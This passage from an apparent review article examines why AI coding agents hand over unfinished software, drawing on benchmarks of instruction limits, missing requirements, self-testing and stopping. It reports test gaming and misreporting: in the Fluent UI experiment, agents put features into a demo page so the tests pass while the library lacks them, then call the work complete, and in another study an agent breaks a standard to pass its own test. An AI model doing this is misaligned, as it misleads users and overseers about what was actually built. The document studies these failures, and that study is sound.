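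The prediction for six rules was off by 31 percentage points on average when it used rates from prompts with only one rule, and by 1 point when it used rates from prompts with all six. On a second benchmark, in which models wrote prose under ten instructions, the errors were 34 and 2 points. Failures on different rules were therefore close to independent, but *p* depended heavily on what else the model had to do.

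The number of rules may not be the whole reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet respected the line limit in 97% of programs when it was the only rule and in 2% when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%. Drops this steep look more like a clash between the line limit and one particular rule. That rule may be the licence, since models may have copied its text with long lines, but Harada and colleagues do not report checking this.

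The share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed fairly stable with the extra rules. But a style rule only constrains how the code looks. Adding fifty features that each need their own code could affect the pass rate differently.

### Requirements in whole projects

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow the same test on larger programs. The study gave nine models 100 projects based on paid freelance jobs, with 512 separately tested requirements in all. The prediction below raises each model's success rate per requirement to the power 5.12, the average number of requirements per project.

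| Model | Requirements met | Complete projects, if failures were independent | Complete projects, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 54% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 42% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 77.8% | 28% | 39% |

All nine models completed more projects than they would if requirements failed independently, by 9 to 17 points. Differences in difficulty between projects would produce this pattern. Suppose a model meets every requirement in half of its projects and 77% of them in the other half. Its average is 88.5%, like GPT-6 Astra's. With five requirements per project, it completes all the easy projects and 27% of the hard ones, or about 64% overall, while the formula predicts 54%. Requirements that share a cause of failure have the same effect.

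The 36% for 50 requirements is therefore a baseline rather than a forecast. The real figure would be higher if failures cluster and lower if *p* falls.

### Hundreds of rules at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) estimated the limit in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* by asking 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, even the best models included only 68%.

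That limit is out of date for this task. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*, GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000 and sometimes refused to answer because the word list resembled dangerous content. Beyond 5,000, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

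A report with 99% of 5,000 words still lacks 50 of them, so it would fail a specification that required every one. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used this stricter standard. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, most of them words to include or avoid, and an essay passed only if it followed every rule. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5:

| Rules | Essays that followed every rule | Success per rule, if failures were independent |
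|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | Not calculable |

If success per rule had stayed at 99.4%, about 77% of the essays with 40 rules would have passed. The added rules were not harder than the original ones. Five structural rules, such as an exact paragraph count, appeared in every prompt, and even when Eliav counted only those five, success still collapsed by the time prompts had 80 rules. One reason may be that an essay is harder to keep to a fixed length when it must contain dozens of required words.

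Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, ruled out such interference by giving GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, a meaningless text and a list of words to replace. Each replacement had one right result regardless of the other rules. The model's accuracy still fell as the list grew, so adding rules was enough to lower *p* for this model. It could handle about 37 rules at 95% accuracy.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on short texts with one to twelve constraints. The average success rate per constraint followed a simple curve:

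success with *k* constraints = 72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added constraint thus cut the rate by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models on average met each one 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Applying the independence formula to the average rate would give less than 0.1% for all eight. The difference probably comes from averaging strong and weak models, because Vasileva found that failures within one model were nearly uncorrelated. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met all its constraints at least half the time when given up to six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. These thresholds don't carry over to software, because some of the constraints, such as avoiding a common letter throughout, are unlike anything in a normal software specification.

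The assumption that a model meets each requirement independently fails most clearly when requirements conflict. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) describes a prompt with eight instructions, one of which was to answer in JSON, a strict data format. GPT-5-mini did so and thereby broke four other instructions, including one to add a heading, which JSON doesn't allow. Of the 231 pairs of instructions tested, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. About 12% of the rest failed significantly more often than expected from the instructions' separate success rates, although the published confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% lies below that figure.

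When given 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them and GPT-5-mini followed 20%, down from about 96%. But Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random from a pool of 22 without removing conflicts. About 91% of the 20-instruction prompts would have contained the JSON rule, which is incompatible with nine others, so some of the decline was unavoidable. When the task was to write code, GPT-5-mini followed 44% of 20 instructions, nearly as many as Sonnet, so a model's capacity for instructions evidently depends on the task.

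### Requirements buried in other text

An experimenter can test burial by keeping the requirements the same and adding other text, or by moving a requirement within the input. Eliav's second experiment did this with facts. Models received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of an invented encyclopaedia and answered questions about single entries near the beginning, middle or end.

Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly. Beyond that, accuracy depended on the model and the layout of the text. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% correctly when the entries were in plain text and 82% to 87% with the other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 87% correctly with plain text, its best layout, and 67% with headings and bullet points. In three-quarters of its wrong answers with headings and bullet points, it replied that it had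 too little information.

Few specifications are long enough to cause this. Even SaaSBench's specifications averaged only about 44,000 tokens, assuming roughly ten tokens per line. Current models should be able to find a requirement in a document of that length when someone asks for it. During a project, however, an agent has to recall requirements without being asked. When it adds a page of reader ratings, for example, it has to remember that only staff may see email addresses, and by then its context also contains code and error messages.

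Earlier research suggests that this kind of unprompted recall is harder. Kutomanov's review describes NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the relevant sentence share no words, so the model has to connect them by meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half of what they scored on short inputs. Those models are old, but the test resembles an agent's situation more closely than a direct question does.

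Errors that seem to come from a requirement being buried in a long input can also come from the number of items the model must handle. The same review describes an experiment that kept the input's length fixed and increased the number of values the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two values to below 5% with 46. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados likewise found, in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, that models' performance declined slightly when they processed 20 to 100 items, such as film reviews, and collapsed with more.

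For coding, the evidence is less direct. Taking the class diagrams out of RealBench's prompts removed information as well as length, so it could not isolate the effect of burying requirements in a long prompt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) combined a required answer format with a persona and a statement of urgency, neither of which added a feature to the program. With all three, GPT-4o mini solved 7.6 percentage points fewer problems than the sum of their separate effects predicted, and GPT-4o solved 4.2 points fewer. The newer GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent loss beyond the predicted sum. The strictest format alone did not hurt GPT-4o mini, which solved 82.0% of problems with it and 78.1% with no format. Surplus text can therefore interfere with coding, but this seems to depend on the model generation.

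Coding agents often get standing instructions from a configuration file in the repository. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites research in which the length and structure of these files, and the position of instructions within them, had a negligible effect on whether agents complied. This suggests that moving a requirement higher in the file would do little to improve compliance.

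Leaving a requirement out of the agent's instructions altogether matters much more. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents worked on open-source projects that had a written policy on contributions made with AI. In 347 runs where nobody mentioned the policy, agents opened the policy file in only 3.5%. When told directly to disclose their use of AI or to verify their work, every agent complied. But a direct instruction can still fail if it conflicts with finishing the task. Agents did not reliably withdraw a contribution when told to, and GPT-5.5 kept its work in all 30 such cases.

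### Requirements nobody stated

Jahan and Wang looked for unstated requirements in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Their study, *How Does ChatGPT Make Assumptions When Creating Erroneous Programs?* (2025), did not remove anything from the exercises. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini what further information would help and what it was assuming in the meantime, and separately had it write the programs. Seventeen programs failed:

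| Cause of the failure | Programs |
|---|---|
| The model listed a wrong assumption | 4 |
| The model made a wrong assumption that it did not list | 3 |
| The model listed a correct assumption, but the code broke it | 5 |
| The model wrote faulty code for a clear requirement | 5 |

For example, one exercise was to sort a list of numbers by the sum of their digits. The model assumed that it should ignore minus signs, but the tests required it to take them into account.

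Jahan and Wang link 71% of the failures to assumptions by combining the first three rows. Only seven of the 17 programs (41%) failed because an assumption was wrong. In five others, the model's idea was right but its code was wrong, so a more detailed exercise might not have helped. They also did not examine the assumptions behind the 147 programs that passed, so it is unclear whether wrong assumptions were more common among the failures.

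SWE-Clar gives an agent an incomplete request and a folder of files, and lets it question a simulated client, a language model that has the full requirements. Each project comes from a job on the freelance site Upwork that paid at least $4,000. Another model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. The agent decides when to stop asking and then builds the software without contacting the client again. Hidden tests check the finished software.

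Li, Wang and colleagues ran two of the models under three conditions:

| Outcome | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | Complete requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, projects that passed every test | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, projects that passed every test | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

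Missing information was the main obstacle for both models. Some of it concerned names and formats more than features. The tests start the program in a particular way and check for particular output, and the initial request often left these details out. An agent that guessed differently could have built something useful and still failed, as in RealBench without the class diagrams. The definition of a requirement error used for the library's service excludes failures to guess an unstated requirement. It does cover the failures that occurred with complete requirements, which still affected 25% to 29% of the projects.

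The agents' instructions were to inspect the files first, then ask focused questions about decisions that affected the work. They had to establish how someone would run the software, what its inputs and outputs would be, and how the client would judge it. They could ask unlimited questions, but when they stopped, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model. The agents met far more requirements than one would expect from these figures because they could sometimes work out the rest from partial answers or the files.

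Agents sometimes misunderstood the answers they received. In a separate run, each model answered questions about what the client wanted. Where the client had fully explained a requirement, 3% to 6% of the models' answers were wrong and another 2% to 15% were incomplete. Models could also understand a requirement but implement it incorrectly. In one project, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for malformed historical data and return nothing for an empty history. But its code turned one kind of malformed input into an empty list and reported no error.

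These results are limited evidence about real commissions because the client is simulated. It answers only what the agent asks, whereas a real customer might volunteer something the agent forgot to ask about. A real customer might also be slower, vaguer or wrong.

### Requirements that arrive late

Users often discover what to ask for next by trying the first version. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in 34 existing repositories. Each task has two to eight stages, and everything requested earlier must keep working. In one task, the user first asks the agent to add a menu for creating connected shapes to a drawing program, and later asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape.

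Twelve models attempted every task in three ways, with the same final requirements and tests:

| How the requirements arrived | Tasks completed, all models | Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Every model completed more tasks when it received the requirements in stages than when it received them all at the start. If late requirements were harmful in themselves, we would expect the opposite. The result fits the evidence on the number of requirements, since each request contains fewer of them.

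But the staged runs also gave agents more chances to work, because each later request started another session, while agents given the full specification had only one. The evaluator also skipped any feature that already worked, so an agent asked for rerouting could tell that it was still missing. A fairer comparison would supply the full specification at the start and then prompt the agent to continue the same number of times. The experiment shows that late requirements need not hurt, but it doesn't establish that staging them helps.

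Late requirements created work that agents handled badly. When a request contained new information, agents implemented the new behaviour on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, but sometimes left earlier requirements unmet. Of the requirements that had passed once and were checked again, 11.4% later failed. When a stage failed and the user reported the problem, agents got everything working within two further attempts only 15.4% of the time. Successful repairs of one requirement left another unmet in 20.9% of cases.

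Inconsistencies in how components handled shared data were the main cause of 32.4% of the final failures on tasks that no model completed, compared with 2.6% on tasks that some models completed. In 75.3% of the unsuccessful runs, agents either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a helper or stand-in. In one example, an internal function for merging data passed the agent's own test, but the live service still behaved as it had before.

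SWE-Clar gave the opposite result when agents had to ask for late information themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26% of the projects when it could question the client throughout coding, and 49% when all questions came first. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 13% and 39%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The agents may also have asked less once they started coding. Their scores on the questions about what the client wanted were also lower, by 13 and 22 points respectively, which fits either explanation. In FeatureLoop, by contrast, the user supplied each missing requirement without being asked.

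FeatureLoop's later requests only add to earlier ones, so it cannot show what happens when a user changes a requirement. Kutomanov's review covers two relevant experiments that did not involve code. In one, models read a stream of updates and had to report the latest value of each item, and their accuracy fell as outdated values accumulated. In the other, models had to follow constraints over a 50-turn conversation. Replacing a constraint midway restored compliance to its initial level, but compliance then declined faster than before.

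### Remedies that act on the specification

Writing down the requirements before coding has the largest measured effect on complete projects. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26 more projects in every hundred when given the full requirements than when it could ask questions, and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 32 more. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 14 to 37 and 20 to 43 percentage points. These requirements came from the client's side and matched the tests. A document that an agent writes for itself may not help, since the designer workflow finished last in E2EDevBench.

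Rewriting a list of instructions as a checklist helps weaker models most. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group related instructions, merge those that overlapped, state which took priority in a conflict, and end with a reminder to verify every item. On prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the share that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11.0 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose by 3.3. Sonnet's share fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Adding filler text or only reordering the instructions barely helped GPT-5-mini, so the gain came from the rewriting. Even with a checklist, GPT-5-mini followed only 32% of the instructions when given 20, up from 20%. The experiment tested written advice rather than code.

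In Vasileva's experiments, asking a model to plan before writing did not change how many constraints it could handle. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by one or two.

Repeating requirements can help when they are scattered. Kutomanov's review reports that the share of instructions followed by three models from 2024 rose by 22.3 percentage points when researchers gathered all the instructions at the end of a long conversation. Much of the models' difficulty was therefore in finding the instructions. Repetition would help less in a short specification that already lists every requirement in one place.

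*ZORO* (2026) tests a system that adds detail to a user's rules for a coding agent and then enforces them as the agent works. With the full system, agents followed 87% of rules about how to work, compared with 35% without it. For rules about the code, the figures were 75% and 59%. Adding detail and enforcing the rules worked best together. Many of the remaining failures came from the rules, which agents followed literally in ways the user had not intended.

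Tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it could catch errors that a clearer specification would probably not prevent. For 6% to 8% of the requirements in SWE-Clar, each model correctly explained what the client wanted but then delivered code that failed the tests. RTADev's handover checks come closest to a test of this tracing, but extra attempts may explain some of their benefit.

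## Experiments on tests and stopping: why unfinished code is handed over

A coding agent can check its own work. After building the lending service, it could record an overdue loan, start the nightly job and notice that no email arrives. Yet agents still hand over unfinished programs, sometimes with a complete specification and plenty of time left. Four causes are plausible, and the evidence for them is uneven:

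| Possible cause | How it could leave the library without overdue emails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests are weak | It tests that the nightly job finishes, but not that a message goes out | Comparisons with independent tests, and traced examples |
| The completion signal covers only part of the request | The library supplies tests of the catalogue, and the agent stops when they pass | One controlled experiment on a single task |
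| The agent reaches a limit on time or output | It leaves the email function for later and never gets back to it | Some for models that write everything in one answer, little for agents |
| Training rewarded passing tests | The model learned to treat passing tests as the goal | No direct experiment |

### A table that works and a library that doesn't

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) tested the second cause. Agents were asked to rebuild an interactive table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web page components, moving it from the web framework React to another framework, Angular. The result had to be a library that other developers could use in their own applications. The task description asked for reusable building blocks and explicitly ruled out "monolithic demos". The working React code was the specification, so there was little room for misreading.

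A browser test can operate such a library only through a page that uses it, so the researchers' 222 tests ran on a demonstration page, which the agent normally built itself. An agent could pass the sorting tests by writing the sorting code in the page and leaving it out of the library. Similarly, a demonstration of the lending service could contain its own overdue finder while the service itself had none. The tests were fair, since the original table passed all 222 and a correct copy would too.

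The agents were two versions of GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5. Each had three runs in each of three conditions:

- Without tests, the agent had to check its work against the original and stop when it believed the library was complete.
- With tests and a warning, it could run the 222 tests and see their names and results, but not their code. Its instructions were to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
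- With tests and no warning, it could stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

Ma and colleagues then examined four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as unused if the library had it but the page used its own version, and as absent if the library had no working code for it.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed in each run | Claude: parts unused or absent | GPT-5.5: tests passed in each run | GPT-5.5: parts unused or absent |
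|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests and a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests and no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real libraries but stopped with 33 to 74 behaviours missing or wrong. They had written unit tests, which check small pieces of code, but these did not cover most of the interactive behaviour. In one run, Claude considered a fuller test in a browser but decided that the unit tests were enough, and its library failed 33 of the hidden tests.

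With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the other run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and stopped after about nine minutes with a library that passed 161. Seven of the 12 runs left at least one part of the library unused or absent, but the scores did not reflect this. Four of the eight runs with a perfect score lacked a page that used the library throughout.

The tests also affected how long the agents worked. Claude stopped after 17 to 27 minutes without tests and after 65 to 221 minutes with them. No run hit a time or token limit, so limits cannot explain these results.

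### Emptying a function to see whether anything uses it

To find unused parts, Ma and colleagues first searched each page's code for calls to the library. They then confirmed the result in three steps:

1. They ran the tests for one part, such as column resizing.
2. They replaced the library function that did the work with one that does nothing.
3. They ran the same tests again.

In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests passed both before and after the change, because the page had its own resizing code. In a Claude run, the same change reduced the number of passing tests from 29 to 17. The researchers repeated the check on all 12 unused parts, and no test result changed. For three parts that the pages did use, tests failed every time.

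This check shows that the page doesn't need the library function, but not that the function is broken. An unused sorting service might work correctly for a developer who imported it, but Ma and colleagues did not test this. An unused part is therefore a less clear requirement error than a missing one.

By the stricter standard, three of the 12 runs lacked something the task required. None of those three included the warning. In one, GPT-5.5 put everything in a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library.

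The zeros in the table's first row should also be read with care. The deliveries without tests had no page that the tests could operate, so the researchers wrote one for each. They designed these pages to call the library, so no part could be left unused. One of these Claude libraries also had no code for arrow-key navigation, but the published table does not mark that part as absent. It is safer to compare the code for selecting, sorting and resizing. All six libraries written without tests contained code for all three, while three of the 12 written with tests available lacked at least one.

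### How far the result reaches

With tests available, Claude left parts unused or absent in two of six runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in five of six. The warning seems to have prevented this for Claude but not for GPT-5.5, which left three parts unused in each of the two runs where it had the warning and used the tests. With so few runs, a split at least as uneven as two versus five would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two agents were equally prone to the problem. Each model also had its own default instructions and tools, so the difference may not be due to the model itself.

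The experiment covers one task, two agents and three runs per condition. It shows that a completion signal can divert work from the requested product, but not how often this happens. The prompt without the warning also differed in several other instructions, so comparing the two conditions with tests doesn't isolate the warning's effect. The task was also unusual because the agent had two places to put the same code. There would be fewer opportunities for this error in a program with only one natural place for each feature.

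It is unclear whether the omissions were deliberate. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that they were. But it then described the library as complete in its closing message, which Ma and colleagues think may mean that the agent did not recognise the gap.

BACKENDFORGE and AgentSWE suggest that how useful a signal is depends on how much of the request it covers. A signal covering the whole service helped DeepSeek V4 Pro in BACKENDFORGE, but in AgentSWE high scores on two visible examples poorly predicted results on the hidden cases.

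### What agents' own tests leave out

An agent without supplied tests must write its own. In E2EDevBench, Zeng and colleagues compared these with the tests that a second agent had migrated from the original projects. (Their paper calls the agents' own tests "original" and the migrated ones "extended".)

| | Agents' own tests | Migrated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per project | 14.9 | 25.3 |
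| Passed | 93.14% | 59.66% |
| Lines of code that the tests ran | 156 | 142 |
| Branches that the tests ran | 40 | 32 |

Some of the gap was almost inevitable because the agents had instructions to keep debugging until their own tests passed. Some migrated tests may also have failed because the second agent adapted them badly. Even so, a user who relied on the agents' tests would have thought the programs were nearly finished, when they met at most about half of their requirements.

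The agents' tests ran slightly more of the program than the migrated tests did, so running less code does not explain why they passed. Their weakness must lie mainly in what they checked. Measuring how much code the tests run cannot reveal a missing feature, because that feature has no code to run. And if a test is based on a misreading of the specification, code based on the same misreading will pass it.

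*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) traced examples of this in nine models from late 2026. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on one growing program, with two to four hours per request. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server with the relevant internet standard in its folder. It reversed the order of a command's arguments, against the standard, to pass a test it had written itself.

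Supplied tests can mislead an agent in the same way if they cover too little. Claude Fable 5.1 built a page-layout engine that passed every public test but gave floating elements the wrong size. Only two public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. Runs that passed had usually compared the program with something independent. For a program that encrypts network connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built a published conformance test suite and fixed the bugs it exposed, whereas a failed run by Gemini 4 Argon had tested against only one existing program. Zeng, Liu and Lin picked these cases from the records afterwards, so the cases illustrate this cause of failure but can't be used to estimate what share of failures it explains.

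Some tests contain almost no checks. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined 660 generated tests that ran successfully, written by DeepSeek alone and by three agents that used it. Many tests replace a real component with a mock, a stand-in that records how other code calls it. In the lending service, a test could replace the mail component with a mock and then start the nightly job. The test will pass even if nobody gets an email, unless it also checks that the job called the mock. For the agents, missing checks of this kind made up more than 44% of the faults in both Java and Python.

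A test can also be a placeholder. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) points out that a test scenario can pass even when all its steps are empty. The benchmark therefore plants faults in working programs and requires a generated test to catch every fault the reference test catches.

An agent can finish its work even after a useless check. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), a project's instructions gave an outdated test command that ran no tests. Claude Sonnet's first check of its fix ran no tests in 19 of 40 attempts, compared with none of 40 when the command was correct. Agents almost always recovered after meeting the outdated instruction, and Sonnet still fixed the bug in nearly every attempt. But each attempt involved only one bug, and an agent building fifty features has many more chances to accept a check that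 ran no tests.

### Stopping with time left

In Multi-step SWE, agents that failed usually had time left, which suggests that time limits are not the main reason for unfinished work. Only 12% of failed requests came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the models, the median failed attempt used 24% to 37% of the time allowed and left 77 to 93 minutes unused. Only Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro often ran out of time, in 39% and 24% of their failures.

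In 26% of the failures, the agent named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program gave "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the inherited code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Agents blamed the time limit in only 3% of failures. In 52%, they reported that the work was complete, with no gaps, and in the rest they left no closing report.

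Not all of these failures were unfinished programs. About a fifth of the requests asked for faster code, and most of the failed programs for those requests gave correct results but were no faster than a reference solution. Also, Claude Opus 5.5, which classified the closing reports, was one of the nine models tested, although it was not told which model had written each report. A second round of labelling agreed with the first 94.5% of the time.

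Zeng, Liu and Lin conclude that the agents' judgement of when they are done limits them more than the time allowed does. The researchers did not vary the time limit, so they cannot say whether more time would help. Agents that leave most of their time unused seem unlikely to benefit from more, unless something also makes them continue.

Older agents also stopped early with no limit in force. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked models to build 104 Python libraries from long descriptions, with as many rounds of work as they wanted and no user to answer questions. The results differed sharply by model:

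| Model | Declared itself finished within 100 rounds | Never declared itself finished | Average rounds | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |

GPT-5 typically set up part of the project and then waited for permission to continue. In ordinary use a reply of "yes" might have been enough, but the benchmark has no user to give one. Its results therefore don't show whether a model was unable to finish or was waiting for a reply. Its definition of stopping early is also crude, because it is based on the number of rounds, regardless of whether the work was done. More rounds did not guarantee a better result. Kimi K2 averaged 275 rounds and passed 22.7% of the tests.

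FeatureLoop comes closer to testing the effect of effort. Agents that received their requests in stages had extra sessions and completed more tasks, but each request was also shorter, which may explain some of the improvement.

Output limits remain a plausible cause of unfinished code when a model writes a whole repository in a single answer, as with RealBench's largest repositories. An agent that edits files one at a time largely avoids these limits.

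### Stopping too late

When agents fix single bugs, they often keep working after the bug is fixed. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in solved runs came after the first correct fix. Most of these steps were checking and exploring, but later edits sometimes broke the fix.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) tried three ways to make agents stop sooner:

- Telling the agent to submit as soon as the fix worked and the relevant tests passed cut the cost by only 8.4%.
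- Asking the agent, at its first passing test, whether it would submit now got a yes in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on, the fix already passed the hidden tests.
- Giving the fix to the same model in a fresh conversation worked less well than a simple rule that counted passing tests. In one agent framework, the judge saved 32.5% of the cost and the rule saved 54.2%, with similar small losses in success.

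These findings appear to be the opposite of those from Multi-step SWE, partly because the studies examined different runs. *Termination Lag* measured successful runs, in which the agent cannot have stopped too soon. Zeng, Liu and Lin measured the time left in failed runs, which would include any that stopped too soon. Neither figure shows whether agents stop too early overall.

The studies suggest that agents are poor at judging when a program is finished, and may either stop too early or keep working after it is done. Consistent with this, Multi-step SWE also found that when the same model sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same request, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. A general instruction to work longer might therefore waste effort on finished programs and do little for unfinished ones, if the agent keeps repeating checks that don't detect what is missing.

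An agent should sometimes stop even when the work is incomplete. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes premature handoff, where the agent stops before it has gathered enough evidence or tried to recover, from over-persistence, where it continues after the evidence shows that it needs outside help. If the lending service lacked the password for the mail server, the agent should finish the code, say that it could not test the emails, and stop.

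### How common are placeholders now?

Complaints about placeholders predate most coding agents. In late 2023, many users found that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, had become "lazy" and wrote comments such as "add the rest here" instead of code. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and in January 2024 released an update meant to reduce the problem.

The developer of Aider, an open-source coding tool, built a benchmark of 89 code-reorganising tasks to measure how often models leave comments in place of code. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to write its edits in a different format, the number of tasks with such comments fell from 12 to 4. The model could evidently write much of the code it had been leaving out, and the required answer format was part of the reason it hadn't.

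Figures for recent agents are scarce, but the experiment in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is well suited to counting placeholders. The researchers emptied functions in existing projects and had four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, write new bodies. An LLM judge then compared each result with the human original. One of the judge's ten labels, "incomplete", covers empty bodies, "not implemented" errors, and returned values with a comment that postpones the work.

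The researchers did not publish how often the judge used that label. They dropped 49 cases for "incomplete features", meaning missing measurements in their statistical analysis, not missing parts of the software. A count from this study would have been too low, because only code that passed the project's existing tests reached the comparison, and most placeholders would have failed those tests.

Two studies allow rough estimates of how often models hand over unfinished code. In E2EDevBench's Gemini 2.5 Pro projects, about one in 40 requirements was left as a placeholder, a figure calculated from the share of placeholders among unmet requirements. In ReqEvolve, three of 288 results from GPT-4.1 contained only imports and empty functions. Both studies used models from 2025. AgentSWE found hollow runtimes in the work of 2026 models, but did not count them across ordinary software.

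Explicit placeholders are therefore probably a small part of the problem, at least on ordinary tasks. Code that implements only part of a feature is harder to count. In one run of the Fluent UI experiment, Claude's library drew a handle for resizing columns and reported how far the user had dragged it, but no code in the library changed the column's width.

Patel and colleagues also found problems in functions that looked finished. Agents sometimes changed how a function checked its input or handled errors, for example by silently substituting a default value where the human code would have reported a problem. With such changes, the odds that a later modification would fail on the agent's code but succeed on the human version were 1.83 times as high as without them.

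### Training that rewards passing tests

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them for code that passes tests. A model trained this way might learn to treat the job as finished once the tests pass and neglect whatever they do not cover. That would fit the behaviour in the Fluent UI experiment. Ma and colleagues raise this possibility but do not settle it. *NL2Repo-Bench* attributes GPT-5's waiting to its being trained to work alongside people, but does not examine how OpenAI trained it.

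None of these experiments varied the training. Doing so would require comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with rewards for passing tests and one without, on a task where the tests cover only part of the request. The two products that Ma and colleagues compared differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training.

### Independent review

Separate reviewers catch unfinished work that tests miss. In *XStack* (2026), agents had to move machine-learning projects to different software and hardware, and could run their code on the new hardware as they worked. The automatic grader passed 58 of the first 140 results, and separate judges rejected 28 of those. In a second phase, on 108 of the failed cases, the grader passed 44 results and the judges again rejected 28 of them. Some programs ran but did not follow the original method, for example by training for a fixed number of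 steps instead of until a stopping condition was met.

Behavioural tests are especially weak when the requirement is to change how a program works while preserving what it does. The old program already passes them all, so an agent can get full marks by changing nothing. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) therefore first checks whether the agent made the requested change, and then runs the behavioural tests. It has a separate category for projects that pass all the fixed checks even though the agent never made the change.

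These reviews took place after the agent had handed over its work, so they show that a reviewer can find gaps, but not that adding a reviewer would lead the agent to close them. Evidence on whether it would is mixed. In E2EDevBench, a separate tester helped with one Gemini model but not the other.

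## Evidence from real use: session logs, work reports and pull requests

A benchmark sets the requirements before the agent starts. In ordinary work, a developer makes a request, looks at the result, and often only then explains what is wrong with it. Records of this work show which failures people run into and what the agent told them at the time, but they mostly omit failures that nobody noticed or mentioned. If an agent left the overdue emails out of the library's service and no librarian noticed, the session would look successful in the log.

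### What session logs keep and what they lose

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from 707 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that saves each conversation with an agent and links it to the resulting code. They were early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool's own repository.

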